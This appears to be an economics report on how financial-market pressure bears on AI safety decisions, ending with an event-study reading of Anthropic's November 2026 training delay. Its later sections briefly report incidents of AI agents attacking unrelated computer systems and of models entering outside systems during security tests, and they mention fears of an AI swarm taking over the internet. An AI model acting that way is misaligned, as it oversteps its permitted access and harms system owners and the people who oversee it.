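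Budish and colleagues tested these possibilities in two ways. First, they looked at cancers for which regulators accept an earlier sign that a drug works, known as a surrogate endpoint, so trials don't have to wait for deaths. Long survival times did not discourage research on those cancers, which suggests that a lack of ideas was not the main obstacle. Second, they compared public funders with private companies and found that long waits discouraged both, but companies significantly more. Among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone, the long waits led to an estimated loss of 890,000 years of life.

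Short-termism may not be the main cause. A patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file for one before trials begin, so a long trial uses up much of the time the company has to sell the drug without competition. Budish and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the effect comes from patents and how much from impatience.

For AI developers, the result on surrogate endpoints is more useful than the patent question. Companies find it easier to fund work that soon produces a measurable result. A team that lowers the rate at which a model helps with cyberattacks can report a number within weeks, but a team studying whether much more capable future systems can be controlled may have nothing comparable to show for years. Better early measures of safety could therefore attract more money to this neglected research. They would help only if they predicted the real outcome, because a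 developer could improve its score on a poor measure without making anything safer.

### Injuries at companies under financial pressure

Workplace injuries bear more directly on safety than research and factories do, and US employers have to record them. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched these records with companies' financial results. They focused on companies that had met analysts' earnings forecasts exactly or narrowly beaten them, because earlier research had found that such companies often strain to reach the forecast. The sample had 35,350 annual records from the workplaces of 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

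Injury rates were about 12 percent higher at companies that only just met their forecast than at other companies. About one worker in 24 was injured each year, compared with one in 27 at the other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. That is roughly five more injuries a year for every 1,000 workers. Injury rates were lower both at companies that missed their forecast and at those that beat it comfortably. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to poor management or a busy year, since badly run companies would often miss their forecast and booming ones would often beat it easily.

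Caskey and Ozel also found signs of how this happened. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that injuries rose with cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and with output per worker. Workers skip precautions when they work faster and get tired when they work longer. The researchers suggest that people think more about a target due at the end of the quarter than about an accident that will probably not happen. They do not think managers knowingly trade injuries for profit.

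The link was weaker where injuries cost the company more: in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise employers' insurance costs by more, and at companies with many government contracts, since governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. These differences are the most useful part of the study for reducing the harm, because each involves something a government or a workforce can change.

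The study shows a correlation, which may have another cause. For example, a surge of orders late in the quarter could both lift earnings to the target and hurry the workers, without any manager thinking about analysts. In contrast, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang) found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow. Those companies invested more in safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it. Their managers also talked more about safety when presenting results.

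Both findings can be true, because analysts publish the forecasts that managers strain to meet and also question managers when a factory has too many accidents. Investor attention may improve safety overall but harm it in the weeks when a company is close to meeting a target. For a newly listed AI developer, the effect would then depend largely on what analysts ask about, and they could hardly ask about a test that the company dropped without disclosing it.

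A company can also neglect safety because it is short of money, regardless of its share price. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and when its cash flow suffered a negative shock, and fell when its cash flow got an unexpected boost. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less. If investors already mark down companies with many injuries, a manager who cuts safety spending to save cash is probably doing so because bills are due and outside money is expensive or unavailable, rather than because shareholders want it.

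Of the injury studies, this one seems the most relevant to a developer with huge computing contracts it cannot cancel. It suggests watching how much cash the developer has and when it must next raise more, as well as how its shares react to news. It also means that access to the stock market could improve safety by giving a developer money it would otherwise have to find by cutting costs.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

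The sale of US nuclear reactors, mostly around 2000, offers evidence on whether a stronger profit motive makes companies careless about safety. Before the sales, a utility's regulator set its prices so that it could recover its costs. When states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which earned money only by selling power at the market price. Critics feared that the new owners would save money on safety.

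*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at those they kept. Safety did not get worse at the sold reactors, and by some measures it improved.

This is probably because safety and profit mostly went together. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing while its owner still pays for the staff and the plant. Under the old system, customers would have paid much of that cost. The new owners had to pay it themselves, so they had more reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns, and many of those faults are also safety problems.

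Hausman could count incidents and unplanned shutdowns, but meltdowns are so rare that a few years of data from about a hundred reactors cannot show whether they became more or less likely. An owner might become good at preventing small faults and still neglect protection against disaster. The new owners also remained under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to close. So the study measured the effect of a stronger profit motive under strict public supervision, and frontier developers do not have that supervision.

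Part of the reasoning applies to AI. Business customers want a model that follows instructions and does not delete their files, so a developer earns more by preventing such failures. But delaying training is more like keeping a working reactor switched off as a precaution. The company gives up sales and gains nothing from its customers, and Hausman's work on reactors provides no evidence that owners under market pressure would willingly make that sacrifice.

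### How investors react to an early recall

Product recalls come closer to a voluntary safety decision, since some companies recall a product early and others wait. Chen, Ganesan and Liu compared the two in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (2009), an event study of consumer goods recalls in the United States from 1996 to 2007. Share prices reacted worse to proactive recalls than to passive ones, and the kind of company or product did not explain the difference.

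Chen and colleagues suggest that share prices fall after an early recall because investors treat it as a sign of a serious defect, rather than because markets punish caution. A company knows more about its product than investors do, so if it acts before anyone forces it to, they may reason that it has seen something alarming. On this explanation, the share price would have fallen anyway once the defect became known.

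The investors might also be right that early recalls involve worse products, since companies probably act fastest when the danger is greatest. Telling these explanations apart would require data on how bad the defects turned out to be and whether share prices recovered when a suspected disaster didn't happen. A share-price reaction measured over a few days also leaves out what a slow company loses later, when injured customers sue.

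Whatever the explanation, managers who expect such a fall have a reason to wait, even if investors don't object to safety. An AI developer that announces an unexpected delay has the same problem, because investors may suspect that the model behaved dangerously or that training went badly. The developer could weaken this signal by requiring every new model to wait the same number of weeks for testing, since investors would then learn nothing about a particular model from the delay.

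### The case that markets are patient enough

Some scholars think worries about short-termism are exaggerated. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, notes in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* that critics have been making the complaint since about 1980. If American companies had been sacrificing their future all that time, their profits would have been poor by 2017, when he wrote, but they were close to record levels. Investors have also kept putting money into young companies that will not make a profit for years, which is hard to explain if they care only about the next quarter.

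Mark Roe, a professor at Harvard Law School, makes a similar case in *Missing the Target* (2022). Spending on research rose during the decades when stock market investors were supposedly becoming more impatient, and they gave their highest valuations to technology companies with long-term plans. Roe accepts that some companies are short-sighted, but he argues that the evidence of short-termism across the economy as a whole is weak, because money that one company hands back to shareholders can pay for another company's investment.

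AI developers fit this argument well, because investors who demanded quick earnings would not have financed Anthropic for years before it expected an operating profit.

The totals rule out the strong claim that the market has been ruining American companies for decades, but they don't show that short-termism does no harm. Profits might have been even higher with more patience, and nobody can observe an economy in which managers ignored the share price. The totals are also compatible with the narrower findings of Asker and colleagues, because the small listed companies they studied make up little of the stock market's value.

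Investors who are patient about profits can still be impatient about growth. They fund a developer through years of losses in the hope that it will lead a very large market, so they may be unwilling to see it fall behind. The billions they have provided are good evidence that they will wait for a return on more computing power, but poor evidence that they will accept a delay in releasing a finished model.

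Roe's argument that matters most for AI is that critics often blame short-termism for harm to other people, such as pollution, that has a different cause. A factory owner who plans to keep the business for 50 years will still pollute if the harm falls on the neighbours. By the same reasoning, high profits are not evidence of safety, since a company may be profitable partly because it doesn't pay for the damage it does to others. If Roe is right, lengthening investors' horizons would do little to protect outsiders.

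### How much of this applies to AI developers

The evidence on earnings targets applies least directly to AI developers. A developer whose value depends on profits in the 2030s has little to gain from beating a quarterly forecast by a cent, and very large companies did not show the weak investment that Asker and colleagues found among small ones. But managers could strain to reach a target for revenue or test scores, as managers at the companies Caskey and Ozel studied apparently did to meet earnings forecasts. Safety testing would be especially likely to be cut in the last weeks before a planned release, when it is often the only work left to shorten.

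Competition probably makes this pressure stronger for AI developers than for the companies in most of these studies. In Graham and colleagues' question, a company that delayed the project lost only that project's return, whereas a developer that delays a model may also lose customers to a rival. There are too few frontier developers to repeat the statistical comparisons, which relied on hundreds or thousands of companies, so researchers will have to learn from individual decisions instead.

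The injury studies probably understate how much short-termism endangers people outside the company. Employers must record workers' injuries and usually pay compensation, and Caskey and Ozel found that financial targets raised injuries less where such costs were higher. Outsiders harmed by an AI system have no union or compensation scheme. Government purchasing could partly substitute for these protections, as it seems to for workplace safety, but only if governments favour careful suppliers, and the US military did the opposite in its dispute with Anthropic.

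Injuries are also common enough for a company to learn from them. A factory that cuts training will see more accidents within a year or two, and its managers can reverse the decision. A developer that cuts its work on catastrophic risks may see no change for years, and could easily conclude that the work was unnecessary.

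## How share prices respond to AI releases and AI risk news

AI news moves the share prices of hundreds of listed companies besides the few frontier developers. Researchers have begun to measure the size of these moves, mostly with event studies.

### How an event study works

Nobody can observe what a share would have done without the news, so researchers estimate it from the share's past behaviour. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers run a regression on a period of ordinary trading before the event, called the estimation window, to find how the share typically moves with the market and its industry. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) uses a window from about 120 to 20 trading days before the event, while *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) suggests a full year that ends two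 days before it. A longer gap between the window and the event helps keep early leaks out of the estimate.

In the simplest version, the market model, the regression produces two numbers. One, a, is the share's average return on days when the market does not move. The other, b, is the percentage by which the share typically moves when the market moves by 1 percent. On each day around the event,

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return).

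The sum of these over several days is the cumulative abnormal return.

Suppose a developer whose shares have a market-model intercept (a) of 0.02 percent and slope (b) of 1.5 announces that it will delay a model. Its shares fall 3.5 percent that day while the market falls 1 percent. The market model predicts a fall of 1.48 percent, so the abnormal return is −2.02 percent. The next day the market rises 0.4 percent and the shares rise 1 percent. The market model predicts a rise of 0.62 percent, so the abnormal return is +0.38 percent. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −1.64 percent, less than half the size of the first day's 3.5 percent fall.

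Researchers then check whether chance could explain a movement of that size. If the developer's abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 2 percent over one day, the standard deviation over two days is about 2.8 percent, so chance could easily explain a fall of 1.64 percent. A movement would have to exceed about 5.5 percent to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20. But an average fall of 1.64 percent across 25 such delays would be clearly significant, because the noise in an average of 25 is only a fifth as large.

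Such a study can mislead even when it covers enough events. If the news leaks, part of the reaction comes before the researchers start measuring. If the company publishes its quarterly results on the same day, they cannot separate the two effects. News from a leading developer may also move share prices across its industry, and researchers who subtract the industry's return then subtract part of the effect they want to measure. Share prices also swing more than usual when important news comes out, so noise estimated from a quiet period can make a result look more certain than it is.

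### How markets respond to new models

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, examined how model releases affect companies across the US stock market. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. They built an index of AI use for January 2024 to April 2026 from the weekly growth in text processed, spending and users. They then measured a company's exposure to AI by how strongly its shares moved with this index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall market.

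Each week, the paper sorted companies by exposure into five groups of about 680. The most exposed group then returned 0.6 percent a week more than the least exposed. The event study compared these two groups around 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and around 36 releases by other developers. From the day of a frontier release to five trading days later, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7 percent. Adjusting for other influences on returns, such as company size and recent momentum, reduced the gap to 0.9 percent, which is statistically significant only at the weaker 10 percent level. The response to the other developers' releases was smaller.

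The gap in returns between the most and least exposed companies began to open before the release date. Measured from five days before a frontier release, it reached about 3.5 percent, which may mean that news of the models leaked. The most exposed companies also earned 0.34 percent more in weeks without a frontier release, so some of the 1.7 percent gap would probably have appeared anyway.

These figures are of little use for judging a developer's own shares. AppLovin, which makes advertising software, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, and the travel company Expedia also ranked near the top. AMD, which designs AI chips, had one of the most negative exposures, and the average for the technology industry was close to zero. The study therefore identifies companies that investors expect to gain as people use more AI. A delay might postpone some of those gains, but the developer responsible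 could fare quite differently.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 24 closed models with 23 open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. The choice between open and closed release affects safety because users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer cannot fix the model centrally after release. OpenAI cited such dangers as its reason for releasing GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. As Björkegren notes, some observers pointed out that the industry became more secretive just as its models became commercially useful.

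His clearest results concern US government bonds. From 15 trading days before a closed release to 15 days after it, the yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to its trend. Around open releases it rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points, although the evidence for the rise is weaker. When he combined the two types of release, the effects roughly cancelled out.

Björkegren chose a long window partly because news of a release can leak. A betting market on the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, began to move four days before the release. With so many releases, the windows overlap, so he used a regression that divides each day's movement among the releases near it. He also repeated the analysis with randomly chosen dates and with the releases randomly divided into two groups. The difference between open and closed models held up well in these tests.

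Higher yields after open releases are hard to interpret. In theory, long-term interest rates should rise if people expect either enormous wealth or human extinction, since both make saving less worthwhile. The higher yields could reflect optimism or fear, which would have opposite implications for safety. They could also have a more ordinary cause, such as companies borrowing to build their own systems around open models.

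Björkegren's results for shares are too imprecise to settle how shareholders view openness. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Over the full period, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases, and many of the estimates were not statistically significant.

Investors sometimes react badly to AI announcements. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck) studied 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024 and found an average abnormal return of −0.176 percent over three days.

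### Three large falls in share prices

The best-known reactions to AI news are much larger than these averages. On 8 February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, or nearly 8 percent, after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. The day before, Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology, so investors were already worried that Google was falling behind.

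Managers could draw opposite lessons from that fall. Google should have tested Bard for longer if investors were reacting to the mistake, or released a chatbot sooner if they were reacting to its lateness. Both may have played a part, and the share price alone is not enough to tell.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost a record $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. An event study with a three-day window around the release date would have missed the fall. R1 was open and reportedly cheap to train, so investors doubted that other developers needed to spend as much on chips and expected lower demand for them. The safety of R1 seems to have had little to do with their reaction.

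Software shares fell in February 2026 after new tools for Anthropic's Claude made investors fear that AI would replace traditional software businesses. Semafor's *AI-fueled stock slide subsides* (2026) reports that the slide eased on 24 February, when Anthropic announced partnerships with software firms. Investors were so nervous that a viral blog post about a bleak AI future had caused a sell-off, so it is hard to attribute any one day's movement to Anthropic.

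For part of this episode, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* compares the share returns of eight companies that maintain or modernise old business software, including IBM and Accenture, with those of sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that may rely on such software. Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, the average abnormal return was −6.39 percent for the service companies and −2.61 percent for the financial ones. Investors apparently expected AI to take work from companies that sell these services and to do less harm to those that buy them.

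However, these returns were measured against a group of seven large software and cloud companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe. Trading in their shares was also unusually heavy, so the same news probably affected them. If these seven recovered on 24 February while the service companies did not, part of the −6.39 percent reflects that recovery.

Anthropic was still private, so it had no daily share price to reflect its investors' view of the tools. The visible losses fell on other companies' shareholders, some of whom might have gained if Anthropic had held the tools back. A large fund that owns shares in both AI developers and the businesses they threaten may therefore oppose a delay less strongly than a fund that owns only the developer.

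### Risk news, failures and regulation

Another approach is to test whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks. If they do, economists say the risk is priced. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained words for both AI and risk. A statistical model grouped the articles' vocabulary into topics, and Shen matched the relevant topics to seven risk domains from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks.

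Four domains received enough weight to test: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. For each domain, Shen measured how strongly each share responded to an unexpected increase in news about it, then checked whether the most responsive shares earned higher returns the following month.

Among the types of AI risk news, only news about misinformation was linked to a reliable premium in share returns. The shares that responded most positively to this news earned 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points more a month than those that responded most negatively, after adjustment for standard influences on returns. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.43 percentage points and not statistically significant. The premium was also present before the release of ChatGPT, so the later surge in AI news does not explain it.

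"Misinformation" is a misleading label for what Shen measured. All of the news came from a single topic centred on elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms, and its prominent peaks came mainly from policy news, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, US executive orders and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen suggests that such news makes future rules clearer. Shares that do well when the rules become clearer do badly when the rules are uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them. On this reading, the premium compensates investors for uncertainty about regulation and has little to do with false information.

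Shen's topic matching gave no weight to AI system safety and failures, the domain most relevant to frontier developers, so the study did not test it and provides no evidence that investors ignore this risk. A premium earned over many months also would not show whether a developer's shares rise or fall when the developer acts cautiously.

Event studies of AI failures give a more direct reason for caution. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value, with larger losses at small companies and in more recent years. Accuracy failures caused the largest losses, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

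That order fits Trout's distinction between customers, who can stop buying, and outsiders, who cannot. A developer that cared only about its share price might therefore put reliability ahead of protecting outsiders.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average loss of 21.04 percent after AI incidents, but they studied only five companies. In a sample that small, one company's collapse can account for most of the average. If four companies lost 5 percent and the fifth lost 85 percent, the average would also be 21 percent. They estimated that the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13 percent over three days.

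On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. This created an unusual experiment in what happens when companies lose access to a model. The ban surprised investors and had no economic motive, so its timing was unlikely to depend on how Italian shares were doing.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines how Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected the share prices of Italian companies, comparing them by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with. A portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed industries and bet against the least exposed lost 1.50 percent in three days and 5.48 percent over the whole ban. When the comparison also included similar companies elsewhere in Europe, the exposed Italian companies fell behind by about 9 percent. Small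 and young companies were affected most.

This is a large effect for a four-week ban on a chatbot. The shares of exposed companies did not noticeably recover in the two months after the ban ended, which may mean that investors feared further restrictions. Some of the loss may also have come from poorer information about the companies. In a later article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues report that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban and published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

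The effect on the Italian market as a whole is much less certain. The 2023 paper found no significant change, but warns that it could not accurately estimate how the market would have performed without the ban. Yet *Boardwalk Empire* (2024) cites the same research as finding market-wide losses of 1.3 to 1.8 percent, depending on the period measured. Comparing companies within Italy is more reliable, because anything else that moved the Italian market that month affected both groups.

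Investors do not always treat regulation as a cost. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* studied the days around the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Companies with both a larger EU presence and faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns than others. Investors may have expected these companies to cope with the new rules more easily than their competitors.

### What a test of safety decisions would need

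Researchers have measured how share prices respond to dozens of model releases, but none of these studies measures how investors respond when a developer itself decides to delay, withhold or restrict a model. The closest case is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, but a regulator imposed it, OpenAI had no listed shares, and researchers measured the losses of companies that used ChatGPT.

Investors can see how good a model is when it is released, but they have to guess the reason for an unexpected delay, as they do with an early product recall. A delay therefore may not have the opposite effect of a release on share prices.

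A direct test would need many more delays. Suppose a delay typically reduces a developer's value by 1.15 percent, the rough cost of a six-week delay, and the developer's shares are as noisy as in the invented example. Researchers would need nearly 50 delays to have a four in five chance of detecting the fall over two days. They would also need a long enough price history, and Anthropic's shares had traded for less than two weeks when it announced its training delay. Alphabet and Meta have long histories, but a delay to one model would barely change either company's value.

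Rivals' share prices could help explain why a developer's shares fall when it announces a delay. Rivals' shares should rise if investors expect customers to switch to them, but fall if investors think the delay reveals a danger common to all frontier models or makes strict regulation more likely.

The test would also have to separate investors' reaction to caution from their reaction to bad news about a particular model. Researchers could compare how share prices respond to unexpected delays with how they respond to fixed waiting periods that apply to every model. They would measure the response to a fixed period on the day the developer adopts the rule.

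The remaining obstacle is that companies may announce only the delays they expect investors to accept. Researchers could get around this by studying delays that arise by chance, as Bernstein did with chance events in stock market listings. For example, a backlog at an outside testing organisation might hold up some models and not others. Investors would learn nothing from the backlog about how dangerous a model is, and the developer could not have cancelled the delay to protect its share price.

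## Anthropic's share price and its training delay of November 2026

Anthropic had been on the stock market for eleven days when it announced that it was delaying its next model for safety reasons. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Anthropic is the only publicly traded company focused almost entirely on frontier models to have announced a safety delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the shares were already climbing steeply and Anthropic was in the news for other reasons.

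### The September essay and its reception

In the months before the listing, several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic. Some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned over AI safety and spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

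Anthropic's chief executive shared some of the concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in mid-September, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also worried about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

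Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators straight away but did not promise to slow down alone.

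Investors had little reason to expect lower earnings, because evaluators cost a developer almost no revenue and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Anthropic was still private, so it had no share price from which to judge investors' reaction to the essay. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself, also points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public.

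Within a week of the essay, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum from launching GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). A company about to sell shares wants a leading product to show investors, but Anthropic would have wanted to respond to a rival's launch even without an IPO.

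### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. In it, the company warned that safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than its competitors' and may affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It added that the directors' duty to the public benefit purpose may conflict with financial performance and affect the value of its shares.

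As an example, the company said it had delayed the pretraining (the initial stage of training) of a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the values a model learns in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which four of its models got into outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic then suspended some of those tests and paused some of the training it considered riskier.

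Companies fill the risk factors section of a prospectus with anything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation are also among the risks listed. Investors can therefore infer little from a warning that safety "may" slow growth about how much growth the company would give up. But anyone who bought at the offer price had notice. Investors who strongly disliked safety delays could stay away, so Anthropic's first public shareholders may have been more tolerant of such delays than investors in general.

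In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the prospectus was reassuring to investors and worrying for safety. He concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would pace its development only if the whole industry did. He also read recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan, which would mean that investors were buying into the process Amodei had proposed to slow.

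Investors were watching growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than three months earlier, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by the company's standards. He estimated from prediction markets that the news lowered the company's expected value by about 4 percent. A delay that visibly slowed sales could therefore disappoint investors too.

### The share price from 19 November

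Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing and then recovered quickly. The table compares their daily price changes with those of the Nasdaq Composite, an index of the companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Change on the day | Nasdaq Composite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, offer | $83.00 | | | |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | | | |
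| 25 November, reported low | $73.85 | | | |
| 25 November, close | about $82.79 | | | |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | +10.98% | +2.31% | +8.67 points |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +15.86% | +1.45% | +14.41 points |

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) gives the last closing price and that day's gain of $14.57, so the previous close, on 27 November, was $91.88. *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the change on 27 November, which implies a close of about $82.79 on 25 November, the last session before Thanksgiving. The low of $73.85 must then have been a price during the day on 25 November, and the shares recovered 12 percent from it by the close.

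By the evening of 27 November, before Anthropic announced the delay, the shares had risen 24 percent from their low. Even after the jump on 30 November, they were still below the price of the first trade.

Published valuations of Anthropic differ partly because they use different share counts. Cirrone and Chu's figure of $1.3 trillion at the offer price implies about 15.7 billion shares. The figure of more than $2 trillion at the first trade implies about 18 billion, which probably includes shares promised to staff but not yet issued. News reports valued the company at $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, or about $97 a share on the larger count. At the close on 30 November, it was worth about $1.67 trillion on the smaller count, up roughly $230 billion that day, or $1.92 trillion on the larger, up roughly $260 billion.

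### The announcement of 30 November

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes the passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better security and better alignment between a model's behaviour and what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

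The essay also described several decisions that had less to do with the training date. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and that some launches had slipped. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research into better models.

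Amodei also proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Under it, all developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. So investors learned at the same time about a training delay, a pause in releases, a change in staffing and a plan to slow Anthropic's rivals by law. They might have disliked the delay but still bought shares because they thought the law would protect Anthropic from faster competitors.

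### Did investors reward the delay?

Anthropic's price history was too short for the market model, so the simplest substitute is to subtract the return on an index. Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 percent on 30 November and the Nasdaq rose 1.45 percent, so the market-adjusted return was 14.41 percent. This assumes that the shares normally move one for one with the index. If a newly listed AI company's shares move twice as much as the index, the figure falls to about 13 percent, which is still very large.

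The shares had also traded on only six earlier days, which gives just five changes between closing prices from which to estimate their usual volatility. With so few, a movement has to be about three standard deviations, instead of the usual two, to be significant at the 5 percent level. The 14.41 percent movement would be significant only if the standard deviation of Anthropic's daily market-adjusted return was below about 4.7 percent. It was probably higher, since the shares had beaten the index by 8.67 percentage points in the previous session without any news of a delay.

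The size of Anthropic's lead also depends on the index used for comparison. Investors had been selling AI-related shares for much of November, when Nvidia lost more than a quarter of its value, and some of these shares rebounded on the last day of the month. Seagate and Western Digital, which make data storage equipment, each rose more than 10 percent, and the memory maker Micron rose 6.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Anthropic's caution is unlikely to have raised the value of companies that sell equipment to data centres. Compared with those three and SanDisk, another storage company, Anthropic's lead shrinks to about 7.7 points. But the rebound was uneven. Nvidia rose only 1.4 percent, so a comparison with chip designers would leave most of Anthropic's gain unexplained.

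*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay at 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before the market opened. The shares opened about 7 percent higher and gained roughly another 8 percent during the day. If investors had simply welcomed the delay, most of the rise should have come at the open, because they already knew about it by then. They may have needed a few hours to take in a long essay, but the later gain could equally have come from something else.

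News about cryptography may have affected the share price. Nolan reports that AI industry insiders had been sharing rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. By Monday evening, EconoTimes was covering Anthropic papers on the mathematics behind newer encryption standards. This work might have alarmed investors, or they might have taken it as a sign that the company had a much stronger model than it was selling. The second reaction would raise the share price however they felt about the delay.

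The small free float probably made the movement larger. At $106.45, the shares Anthropic had sold in the offering were worth about $104 billion, less than half of the company's gain in market value that day. A modest amount of buying can therefore change the valuation by a much larger sum. Investors who want to bet against a company normally have to borrow its shares first, which is hard when few are available, so the price may mostly reflect the views of optimists.

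The gain is also too large for lower risk alone to explain. By the earlier calculation, a six-week delay to the whole company costs shareholders about 1.15 percent. For shareholders to gain 14.41 percent overall, the delay would have to save about 15.6 percent of the company's value, which means cutting the chance of total ruin by more than 15 percentage points. If investors had thought Anthropic faced a danger that large, and that six weeks of work would remove it, they would hardly have valued the company at about $1.5 trillion the evening before.

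A more plausible explanation is that investors saw the delay as a sign that Anthropic was comfortably ahead of its rivals. They may also have expected it to save money on computing. In either case, they would have been responding to what they inferred about the business rather than to the delay itself, and a developer that was behind or short of money could not expect the same response.

The day's gain also doesn't show that the delay cost shareholders nothing. A fall of 1.15 percent would have been about $1 a share, too small to detect on a day when the shares gained $14.57. Good news about cryptography or a rebound in technology shares could have hidden even a much larger fall. Prices from the minutes before and after the essay appeared would help, because less unrelated news arrives in a few minutes than in a day. But the essay appeared before the market opened, when few people trade,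 so those prices would also be noisy.

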